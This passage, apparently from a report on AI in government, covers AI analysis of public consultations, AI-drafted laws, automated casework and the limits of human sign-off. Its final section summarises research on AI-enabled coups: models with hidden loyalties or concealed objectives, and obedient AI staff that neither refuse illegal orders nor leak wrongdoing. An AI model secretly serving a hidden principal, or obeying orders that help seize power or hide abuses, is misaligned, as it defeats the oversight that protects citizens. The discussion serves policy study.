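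A signed speech or order that closely matched an AI draft would be evidence of level 2. Level 3 would require a procedure in which the AI recommends a decision and the minister approves or rejects it. Effective authority is harder to detect. A minister who accepts 95 of 100 recommendations may have stopped using her own judgement, or the AI may be giving good advice that matches what she would have decided herself. Files in which her officials, working without the AI, recommended something else would help show which is true. If she followed the AI's recommendation in nearly all of those cases and could not explain why, the AI would be making the decisions in practice.

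To find such files, an auditor would need the officials' original advice, the minister's question, the model's full answer and the final decision, all dated. Kyle's released log contains only the questions and answers.

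## AI in public consultations and law drafting

Governments have published much more about using AI to sort public comments than about ministers' questions to chatbots, which leave little record. Before changing a policy, many governments publish a proposal and invite comments. The British government runs 500 or 600 of these consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials have to summarize the responses in a few pages for ministers, and whoever writes the summary has considerable influence over what the public appears to have said.

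### From the inbox to the decision

In March 2025 the British government proposed to reform sickness and disability benefits, and asked the public 17 questions about its plans. The Department for Work and Pensions received 47,983 responses, according to its *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025), but only 14,763 answered the department's own questions. Nearly all the others came from members of one campaigning platform, which had written its own surveys.

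The department analysed the answers with Consult, a tool from the Incubator for AI, a team in the science and technology ministry. Consult first drew up a long list of themes, or points that several people make, for each question. Themes on a proposal to restrict adverts for unhealthy food, for example, might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper", according to DSIT's *Consult*. Policy officials then merged, split, reworded and added themes to produce a shorter list. A language model matched every answer to the themes on that list, and the tool counted the matches. Officials could filter the results on a dashboard and read the original answers. The published report gave a short summary for each question and, for most, a table of the ten most common themes.

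One question asked how to support people who would lose a disability benefit, the Personal Independence Payment, under stricter rules. The most common reply was that the government should keep the existing rules, which it had not asked about. The department reported this anyway, as 52% of responses. (The count it printed, 5,917, is only 47% of the 12,526 responses it gives for that question, so the figures don't quite fit together.)

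Ministers dropped the stricter rules while the consultation was still open, months before the analysis came out, so the published summary can't explain the most important decision. The government credits Consult with a bigger role elsewhere. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a UK government press release from October 2025, states that the tool helped to speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but does not suggest that AI changed the outcome.

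In both cases, people made the decisions using information from AI, which is the lowest level of delegation. But an official who reads only the summary has to trust that it reflects what the public thinks.

### Where unusual views drop out

An unusual point raised in a consultation can drop out of the analysis at several stages. It may never become a theme, or officials may merge it into a broader one. The model may fail to match it to a theme, or it may rank too low to appear in a table of the top ten.

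The first live trial of Consult showed some of these losses. The Scottish Government had asked how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials checked every match and could mark an answer "Other" if it raised a point missing from Consult's list. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials used "Other" 793 times and Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed a label for answers that gave no reason. Some of the 793 were mistakes or just negative comments, but Consult was clearly poor at detecting that its list was incomplete.

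The officials caused part of the problem by shortening Consult's original list of themes. When they reviewed the "Other" answers, they found that the longer list had covered most of the missing points. They advised other departments to trust the AI's themes more. But some of their changes were useful, such as splitting one theme about all legally protected groups into a separate theme for each group.

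In the benefits consultation, many answers fell outside the top ten themes. "Other" accounted for 32% of the answers to the first question and 64% of the answers to the last, which asked about the future delivery of a scheme that helps disabled people at work. The category combined rarer themes with answers that made no real point, so a reader can't tell how many ideas it contains.

Analysts lost unusual views before AI too. They often built their list of themes from a sample, and the transport ministry's guidance recommends 100–200 responses. If a fraction p of respondents hold a view, the chance that a random sample of n responses misses it entirely is

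(1 − p)ⁿ.

A sample of 150 responses has about a 5% chance of missing a view that 2% of people hold, but a 47% chance of missing one that 0.5% hold. In a consultation with 100,000 responses, 0.5% would be 500 people. Consult looks for themes in all the available responses, so it could pick up more rare views than the old method, as long as the later stages don't drop them.

The Department for Transport has a separate tool designed to find rare themes, which the department calls "golden insights". Its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) found that, without human help, the tool detected about 75% of the themes that human analysts had identified. The department therefore has people read a random sample of responses and correct the list of themes before the tool uses it.

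Summaries written by AI have a similar weakness. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well several models summarised 1,000 opinions at a time. Every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest, and the paper suggests that models overlook them because they are scarce.

The choice of model also affects what officials see. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food stamps. All four could tell support from opposition, with average accuracy between 93% and 96%. But one model sorted the comments into an average of 137 themes and another into 237, and any two models shared only about 3% of their theme labels. Some of the mismatch in labels is wording, since "cost" and "expense" would count as different labels. Rewording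 the instructions made less difference than switching models.

Najera and colleagues then gave the models a fixed list of 17 categories from human experts. The deepest disagreements disappeared, but the researchers argue that the list only hid them, because some comments made several arguments at once. In a smaller test on 40 comments, a person who saw the models' labels often arrived at an interpretation that matched none of them. An agency that tested only whether its model could tell support from opposition would have no reason to prefer any of the four models, and would not learn that its choice of model had changed the list of arguments the minister received.

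### How well Consult agrees with people

The Incubator for AI built Consult and wrote its evaluations. The transport ministry and the Alan Turing Institute likewise evaluated the tool they had developed together. Both groups published their methods in unusual detail, so readers can see where the results overstate how well the tools perform.

The main measure is the F1 score. Suppose a reviewer finds three themes in an answer and Consult finds two of them. Everything Consult found is right, so its precision is 1, but it found only two-thirds of the themes, so its recall is 0.67. The F1 score is

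2 / (1/precision + 1/recall) = 0.8.

A score of 1 means perfect agreement. People don't reach it either, because they disagree about what an answer means.

| Consultation | What people checked | AI against people | People against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures (Consult) | Every answer, from 2,207 respondents | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier evaluation |
| Water industry review (Consult) | A sample; two groups of reviewers | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
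| Disability benefits (Consult) | 87,738 answers; 125 reviewers | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport tool, reviewers working blind | 11 questions | 0.75 | Varied by question |
| Transport tool, reviewers seeing the AI's labels | 7 questions | 0.93 | Varied by question |

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covers the benefits consultation, concludes that Consult agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other. This comparison is biased towards Consult because reviewers saw its labels before deciding whether to change them, and anyone in a hurry would tend to accept them. In the transport results, the score was 0.75 when people worked independently and 0.93 when they corrected the tool's work. The gap suggests how large this effect might be, although the questions also differed.

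The scores of 0.71 and 0.82 also come from different phases of the evaluation, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes between the phases. For answers from an outside campaign, the Incubator for AI reported that Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers in the first phase, while the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. Consult's score rose to 0.86 in the second phase. This large increase suggests that much of Consult's apparent lead over people may come from the change of phase.

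Consult's developers argue that small disagreements matter little because policymakers care about which themes are most common. In the Scottish trial, officials' corrections usually moved themes by about one place or less in the ranking, but on the second question they changed which theme was most common. Consult had counted 318 answers for one theme and 277 for another, and the corrected counts were 250 and 329. The benefits evaluation left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, so its ranking test doesn't measure how well Consult handles rare views. The evaluation found that Consult was equally accurate for people with and without a disability.

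### Two hours and £240

According to the UK government, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water review in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 1,605 responses through its official website and about 48,000 through four campaigns, so most were not written from scratch. The commission handled two campaigns separately because they did not follow its questions.

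Twenty-two hours of checking works out to less than two seconds per response. Officials in the Scottish trial took a median of 23 seconds to check an answer, and at that pace, 22 hours is enough to check about 3,400 answers. So people checked a sample. This is a sensible way to test a tool, but it can easily miss an argument that only a few people made.

Consult still appears to save money. The older method costs up to £100,000 per consultation, and early tests suggested that Consult would be 400 times cheaper, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. That ratio is roughly £100,000 divided by £240, which excludes the cost of checking. The government estimates that analysing consultations takes 75,000 working days a year and costs £20 million in staff time, or about £267 a day. At that rate, 22 hours of checking adds about £800. Consult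 would then cost about a hundredth of the £100,000 maximum, excluding the cost of building and evaluating it.

Officials are likely to check less as they gain confidence. The Scottish Government read every response to its consultation, met practitioners and took advice from an expert group, according to its *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. In May 2025, the UK government announced in *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that major consultations would soon use Consult without officials reviewing every response. The Department for Transport, whose tool has analysed 200,000 responses, now makes it optional to formally check how the AI matched answers to themes. It prefers that people spend their time getting the list of themes right and interpreting the results. That is probably a good use of their time, but it means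 fewer people will read what the public wrote.

Consult is still far from routine use. The UK government's *Consult* (2026) reports that in July 2026 demand exceeded capacity and civil servants could join a waiting list, with a full rollout planned for 2027. Other parts of government are testing similar tools, including the housing ministry (MHCLG), whose *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a pilot to help planning teams sort comments on local plans.

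### When anyone can write an expert comment

AI also makes comments much easier and cheaper to write. In the United States, agencies have to invite comments on most proposed rules, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. Broughel, who doubts that better tools will change what agencies want, argues that the effort and expense of writing a good comment used to be useful. A good comment took expert knowledge and perhaps a lawyer's time, so agencies could treat a polished one as a sign that its author had something at stake and something worth saying, neither of which they can observe directly.

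Suppose a rule seriously affects 100 firms, and 80 of them pay for a detailed, polished comment. Another 1,000 people have no real stake, and 20 of them do the same. An official reading one of these comments can be 80% sure that it comes from an affected firm. If AI makes such comments nearly free, all 100 firms might submit one, along with 500 of the others. The official then has six times as many to read, and only one in six comes from an affected firm.

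Broughel compares this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones won't pay much for any, so owners of good cars stop selling. Agencies that can't tell which comments to take seriously may discount them all, and people with real knowledge will then stop putting in the effort.

The argument is strongest for claims an agency can't check, such as a shopkeeper's statement that a rule would force her to close. It is weaker for a comment that points out a mistake in the agency's arithmetic, because the mistake is real no matter who found it. The cost of writing comments also kept people out. Broughel himself notes that the largest regulated firms have long dominated the process and that some overwhelm agencies with technical material. A small firm can now use a chatbot to answer them in equally technical terms.

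Public consultations can be flooded with fake comments without generative AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. Broughel reports that it received about 22 million comments, and that New York's Attorney General concluded nearly 18 million were fabricated. One college student used ordinary software to submit more than 7 million under invented names. Companies working for the broadband industry submitted millions more in real people's names, mostly without their consent. Many of these comments repeated stock phrases, which helped investigators spot them, but a language model could have given each one its own wording and an invented life story.

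### AI at both ends

Counting how many answers raise a theme is much less informative when AI both writes and reads the comments. Consult's main output is a ranking of themes by that count, and matching an answer to a theme doesn't show whether a person with a stake in the matter wrote it. In the last question of the benefits consultation, the most common theme appeared in 1,098 answers and the tenth most common in 224. A chatbot could write 1,099 invented answers in an afternoon. Submitting that many with the same new point would have put it first in the published top ten, and 225 could have been enough to put it on the list.

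Officials can set aside identical letters, but not a thousand differently worded letters that make the same point. The opposite problem is just as likely. If thousands of real people ask the same few chatbots for help, their comments may start to sound alike, and an official could mistake them for a fake campaign. The comments may also lose the unusual local details that made them worth reading.

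The law gives agencies some protection, because a consultation isn't a vote. An agency has to answer a good argument even if only one person makes it, and it can reject a bad argument no matter how many people repeat it. But a department that finds arguments by counting how often each theme appears has partly turned the consultation into a poll without a random sample.

One likely response to floods of AI comments is for officials to pay more attention to organisations they already know. The Independent Water Commission had policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups, and used Consult to help analyse the public's answers to its questionnaire. This was reasonable because the long submissions contained technical evidence that did not fit the questionnaire. But if AI comments make the public's answers less credible, the companies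 and campaign groups whose submissions experts already read will gain influence.

Governments could ask commenters to prove who they are, though this would deter people with reason to fear their employer or the state. They could also invite a random selection of citizens, or hold meetings in person, which invented commenters cannot attend. The Department for Work and Pensions held 18 public events alongside its written consultation.

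### Laws that AI drafts

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT to draft a bill to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the text unchanged and told his colleagues where it had come from only after all 36 councillors had approved it. By his account, ChatGPT also added provisions he had not asked for, including a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter.

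*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) calls this the first law written entirely by AI. AI did write all the words, but Rosário chose the problem and the remedy, and the council could have amended or rejected the bill. The case belongs at level 2, where AI drafts, except that the person responsible corrected nothing. The deadline is more interesting than the authorship, since it was a small policy choice that no elected official had thought of and that became law because nobody objected.

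Legislators have never written most of their own bills. A 2019 investigation by USA Today and two partners found that American state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills over eight years that were copied almost entirely from model bills supplied by companies and interest groups. A chatbot that helps a legislator write her own bill could give her more control than copying a model bill does. Schneier and Sanders make a similar case, provided that the tool is trustworthy and she alone controls it. If party leaders or powerful interest groups use AI to write their demands into everyone else's bills, members will lose influence.

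By the end of 2024, 20% of staff in American state legislatures reported using AI and another 40% were considering it, according to Schneier and Sanders. The figure is two years old and almost certainly too low now. It also combines very different uses, counting a staffer who asks AI to summarize a hearing the same as one who asks it to draft a tax clause. Also by the end of 2024, the French government had produced its own model to help parliament deal with amendments.

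AI can also propose which rules to remove. In 2025 DOGE, the American cost-cutting body, introduced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules, according to Schneier on Security. Supporters of AI have made similar proposals in Ohio, Virginia and Congress. Repealing a federal rule normally requires the same public process as making one, so a rule the tool marks for repeal stays in force until an agency proposes the repeal, considers comments and defends its reasons. Schneier on Security does not identify anyone who checked the tool's choices or any rule an agency repealed because of them.

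A lawyer who spent one hour checking each of 100,000 rules would need more than 50 years to finish. If the tool were wrong about 2% of them, it would mark 2,000 rules for repeal by mistake, perhaps including some that Congress requires. Ireland has shown that a country can clear out obsolete laws without AI or a partisan aim, by having people read them. A government that wants to go faster can use AI to find candidates for repeal, but it still needs enough lawyers to find the mistakes before a court does.

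## Decisions on individual cases, and what human sign-off is worth

Most people deal with the state through decisions about themselves, such as a tax bill, a visa or a refused benefit. Large offices make millions of these decisions a year, too many to check each one as slowly as a lawyer reviews a proposed repeal. Governments that bring AI into casework usually promise that an official will approve the result. That promise is worth little if the official has no time to disagree or gets into trouble for disagreeing.

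### How a claim moves up the levels

Suppose a parent applies for a travel allowance for a disabled child. The office may at first use software only to sort applications, sending complete ones to a fast queue and doubtful ones to an investigator. This is level 1, because a caseworker still decides every claim, but a family whose application goes to an investigator may wait for months. Sorting can also affect the decision if investigators come to expect a problem in every file they receive.

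Once the office reaches level 3, an easy next step is to send approvals without a caseworker's signature, since nobody appeals an approval. If a backlog builds up, the office may send refusals unsigned too, and offer a review to anyone who asks. This is level 4, and how much it differs from level 5 depends on who asks for a review. If 3% of refused families appeal, no official looks at the other 97%. Those who appeal may have more free time or better advice, so their cases won't necessarily be the ones the software got most wrong.

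### Rules that calculate and agents that interpret

Tax offices reached level 4 without AI. Since 2017, German law has let them issue an assessment entirely by computer, and an official reviews it if the taxpayer objects. The software mostly adds up figures and applies rates set by the legislature.

Fixed rules can still go badly wrong. From 2015, the Australian government looked for welfare overpayments by spreading people's annual income from tax records evenly over the year. Someone who worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six therefore appeared to have hidden earnings. In 2020 the government agreed to repay about 470,000 debts. But the mistake was the same in every case, so officials could find the affected debts once the government had conceded that averaging was unlawful.

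An AI agent could avoid the Australian mistake by reading the payslips, noticing the six-month gap and writing to the employer. But its own mistakes would depend on the wording and details of each file, so the office would learn little from one successful appeal about which other cases to reopen.

Agents also change what an official approves. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes systems in which a person sets the goal and the boundaries but doesn't direct each step. A supervisor might approve an instruction to clear this month's claims, and the agent would then choose which documents to request and which explanations to accept. The group's members come from several governments and write for themselves, not for the OECD. They expect real benefits from agents but think capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to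 keep the systems safe.

### Half of a government in two years

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move within two years to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He also said the government would assess ministers and directors partly on how fast they adopted it. This gives ministers more reason to automate quickly than to report that an agent isn't ready.

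In May the cabinet approved the first services for the project. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* lists four categories of services, for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, but no individual services. The cabinet also approved training for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. Nine technology companies have since agreed to support the project, as Ata reported in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*.

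The government launched its first four agents the same month, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Their descriptions in the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* are much more modest than the April announcement. The customer service agent finds information for staff and the tax agent improves data verification and review, so both sound like level 1 or 2. The technical support agent "manages IT services", so it may act on its own, but it does not decide anyone's claim.

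Much of the work since then has been planning. In June more than 300 officials and specialists from 50 federal bodies met to identify priority services, Virgin Radio Dubai reported. In August more than 100 officials attended a workshop to start the project's strategy, foresight and policy work, under the principle "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (ANI, 2026). By September the project had finished a first phase of building skills and ranking services, and a ministerial council cleared it for implementation, Middle East AI News reported.

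The cabinet also uses the technology itself. In September it approved a system of 32 AI advisers that assess proposals and make recommendations, and another system to help issue cabinet decisions, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. Ministers still decide, so this is level 1 or 3, depending on whether they must respond to the recommendations.

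The government does not appear to have published how many decisions agents make. It reported 308 million digital transactions across 1,633 services in 2025, but a digital transaction needn't involve AI, and the project didn't begin until after that year ended. The target is also hard to check. Half of 1,633 services is about 817, and a government could automate the 817 least used without affecting most people's cases, or automate a few very busy ones and affect nearly everyone.

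The wording has softened too. The strategy that the cabinet approved in November aims for models "supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*. That target could include an official using an agent to find a file, which would not have counted as autonomous decision-making.

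Residents will first notice the change in March 2027, when the government plans to launch Mira, an assistant for tasks such as renewing visas and passports. TAG 91.1's *UAE unveils 'Mira', first AI assistant, to speed up government services* reports that Mira should cut a passport renewal from five minutes to two. The industry minister, Sultan Al Jaber, said that combining 15 services had saved employees 14,600 working hours. If that is a yearly figure, it equals about eight full-time jobs. Renewals are among the easiest decisions to automate, because most applicants plainly qualify.

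Harder cases will need a rule about what an agent may decide alone. The UAE has announced an "agent control tower" to follow AI decisions, according to Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. AI systems and human reviewers will audit it continuously, according to Faisal's *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (2026). But Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (2026) points out that no government has published a reliable method for separating tasks an agent can do alone from those where it should only recommend. Germany's ban on automating discretionary decisions is a rough version of such a method, but it depends on officials agreeing about where discretion begins.

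### Estonia's identity codes for agents

Estonia has started with the AI agents that people use to deal with the government. In June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a proposal for "AI ID codes", which would let an agent act for a person, company or organisation within limits that others can verify and audit, according to the Government of Estonia's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026). At present a person who wants an AI assistant to file a form may have to give it access to everything she can do online. With a code, she could limit the agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a set amount, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*.

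These permissions resemble the lower levels of delegation, but it is the citizen who delegates. An agent that applies for a benefit doesn't decide who gets it. Luukas Ilves, co-founder of an initiative on AI agents in government, stresses that the plan gives agents no legal personhood and only extends Estonia's existing system for acting on someone else's behalf (Ilves, *Built for Delegation*, 2026). A government spokesman said much work remained before Estonia could issue the first code (ABC Color, *Estonia planea crear identificaciones digitales para agentes de inteligencia artificial*, 2026).

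A ministry could use the same design for its own agents. If each agent had an identity and a recorded limit on its authority, a court could find out who had allowed it to refuse claims. But the record would not show whether the official who approved a particular refusal had read the file.

### Sixty-seven seconds a case

Suppose an agent prepares 400 decisions overnight, and one official has a 7.5-hour day to sign them. If she takes no breaks, she has

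27,000 seconds / 400 = 67.5 seconds

for each. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, she can read 270 words, about the length of a one-page letter. She can check that the refusal makes sense, but she can't also read the payslips and medical reports it relies on.

She could concentrate on difficult cases instead. Spending ten minutes on each of 40 cases would take 400 of her 450 minutes and leave about eight seconds for each of the other 360. This is a good plan if something reliably picks out the right 40. If the agent picks the cases it is least sure about, she will have only about eight seconds to catch each mistake it made confidently.

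A proper review might take 15 minutes. One official could do 30 a day, so the office would need more than 13 officials to review all 400. Using the agent would then save far less, and a manager looking for savings would find them mainly by shortening the reviews.

### How often officials overrule software

Polish job centres are the best-known example of officials rarely overruling software. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the group but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to official figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. Clerks had little time and worried about how their supervisors would react. The figure could miss some disagreement, because a clerk who disliked a result might have entered different answers instead of overruling it. The government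 abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. Officers can raise the estimate, but the Eticas Foundation found in a 2022 audit that they left it unchanged in 95% of cases.

By contrast, judges in Kentucky overruled their default more than two-thirds of the time, according to Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The default, set by a 2011 law, was to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money for bail, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. Judges have more independence than job centre clerks. They may also be blamed for following the default if someone they release commits a crime, whereas clerks in Poland took a greater risk by departing from the software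 than by following it. How often officials overrule recommendations may therefore depend as much on who gets blamed as on how good the recommendations are.

Michigan's unemployment agency offers a rare comparison between decisions made with and without human involvement. Between 2013 and 2015, the agency used its MiDAS software to accuse claimants of fraud, often with nobody checking. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. Among about 31,000 findings in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong, which still left thousands of people wrongly accused. Staff may have caught many mistakes, but the two groups of cases probably differed in other ways too.

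Language models add a written argument to their recommendations, and a wrong argument can mislead professionals, as it did the doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar effect on management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They gave some of the consultants GPT-4 for a business problem on which it tended to give a convincing but wrong answer. About 84% of the consultants who worked without it were correct, compared with 60–70% of those who used it. Current models would probably solve that problem, but the experiment also tested whether professionals notice a well-written mistake.

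Better software may make reviewers less careful. In an earlier experiment, Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters each assess 44 job applications with help from AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and made less accurate judgments than those with the weaker one. This is roughly what Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, since checking a good assistant brings less benefit than checking a poor one.

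Rare mistakes are also harder to spot. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. An official who sees 99 good recommendations in a row is in a similar position, although reading a claim is a very different task from searching a picture.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require, and that the promise of oversight helps governments justify using faulty systems. His first conclusion may be too sweeping, since Kentucky's judges often disagreed with the algorithm, but their disagreement doesn't show that they caught its mistakes.

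### Few overrides or few mistakes

A department with a low override rate can reply that its software gives good advice. It may be right. Suppose a share e of recommendations are wrong, an official catches a share c of those, and she wrongly overturns a share f of the correct ones. Then

override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·f

and the share of decisions still wrong after she signs is

e·(1 − c) + (1 − e)·f.

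An official's override rate alone doesn't show how well she catches the AI's mistakes. Suppose she never overturns a correct recommendation. If 1% of recommendations are wrong and she catches them all, she overrules 1% and no mistakes remain. If 20% are wrong and she catches one in twenty of those, she also overrules 1%, but 19% of the final decisions are wrong.

Human review can make decisions worse. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, and the official catches half of those but overturns 2% of the correct ones, the error rate rises to about 2.5%. In that case, the office would do better to drop routine sign-off and spend the money on appeals.

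An office can help separate the two explanations by having a second official decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the recommendation. If officials who see the recommendation agree with it 99% of the time, and those who don't see it reach the same answer only 85% of the time, the recommendation is changing what officials decide. The change may be for the better, so experienced reviewers then have to judge the disputed cases. The office should also compare pairs of officials who both decide without the recommendation, because caseworkers often disagree with each other.

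An office can measure c directly with seeded errors. It plants recommendations it knows are wrong, counts how many the official catches, and removes them all before any letter goes out. Airports already do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff check. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, or the test will make the checking look better than it is.

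Allegheny County in Pennsylvania ran such a test by accident. Its child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and a technical fault produced some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overruling it needed a supervisor's approval. The staff could also check the score against the caller's account and the family's records, whereas an official with 67 seconds and a summary written by the same agent has much less to work with.

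If the office with 400 decisions a day planted four errors daily, it would plant 80 in a month of 20 working days. If the official caught 20 of them, the office could be fairly confident that she catches between 17% and 36% of such mistakes. At her usual pace, she would spend four and a half minutes a day on the planted cases.

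## AI staff that never refuse orders

An official who reviews an AI's decisions can catch its mistakes. She can also refuse an order from her superiors, and some rulers might want to automate her job for that reason. If AI systems did the work of clerks, police officers and soldiers, and obeyed whoever commanded them, a handful of people could run a state without persuading anyone else to help. AI would make most of the decisions, as in the gradual scenarios, but on behalf of those few people.

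### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. By advanced AI, it means AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues describe three developments that could weaken this check.

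A leader might acquire an AI workforce loyal to him alone, even without plotting to do so. In one scenario, officials hurry to replace soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival power. They train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. A president who wanted obedient systems only to get his programme through could later use them for something worse, with nobody left to stop him.

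AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built them. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered this deception basic and easy to detect. They expect such deception to become harder to find once AI does most of the work of building new AI, because fewer people will be watching. Inspectors also need good access. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which the teams that could examine a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

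A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as used to take three years. If so, a company four months ahead would have an advantage like ChatGPT's over GPT-2.

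These dangers reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive whose engineers are all obedient AI systems has no human staff who might notice a hidden loyalty in the next model.

Davidson and colleagues call the risk "alarmingly high" but give no probability. They argue that a coup would need fewer willing people, but they don't claim that anyone will attempt one or say how many leaders would want to seize power. The dangers from openly and secretly loyal AI also depend on governments or armies deploying it with serious gaps in their safeguards, although Davidson and colleagues expect heavy scrutiny of military AI. Exclusive access is dangerous even without such deployment, because a small group could use the best AI to plan a takeover. In *AI 2027*, the oversight committee guards against this by sharing the conversations its members have with the AI.

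### What officials contribute besides labour

In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order, but the refusals showed the public that two senior lawyers thought it was wrong. After an outcry, Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor and resigned the following August.

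People can also refuse an order by carrying it out slowly. On 3 December 2024, then-President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops and police to the National Assembly. He told commanders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, according to the Constitutional Court's ruling (unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025). Police blocked the entrances, and some lawmakers had to climb over walls. But The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* describes how the troops hesitated in front of citizens who stood in their way. Within two and a half hours, the lawmakers had voted to demand an end to martial law.

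The court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 and found that the vote had been possible only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police". Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that in February 2026 a criminal court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for insurrection and the former national police chief to 12 years, and that both Yoon and the prosecution appealed. Human officials were an unreliable safeguard because some obeyed, but enough held back to give the lawmakers time to vote. No government would knowingly buy robots that hold back in this way.

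Officials also leak evidence of wrongdoing. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda from May 2026, gives several American examples. The public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq because people inside the government spoke up. AI systems designed to protect government secrets would not leak such evidence by default.

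Suppose an illegal scheme needs 20 officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of leaking it. The chance that it stays secret is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

If 20 copies of one model do the work instead, they will tend to make the same choice. A model with a 10% chance of reporting the scheme would leave it secret 90% of the time, while a model that reliably reported such schemes would expose nearly all of them. Replacing people with copies therefore makes the result depend much more on how developers train one system.

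An AI system may know the law better than most officials but less about what is happening around it, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to be easier to fool with false information. A soldier outside a parliament can see whom he has come to arrest and knows he could go to prison for it. An AI system has no fear of prison, though someone could design it to act as if it did.

### A president's preferences in every office

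The US president nominally directs nearly three million federal employees, many of whom can delay an order or interpret it in their own way. Harry Truman predicted that "nothing will happen" when his successor, General Dwight Eisenhower, gave orders from the Oval Office.

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI could give presidents the control they have lacked. Staff could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to compare every memo with his priorities. Even a diligent president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. The model could supply his "opinion" on the rest, such as wetland permits or the labelling of organic food, and he could check a sample of its decisions to keep it accurate.

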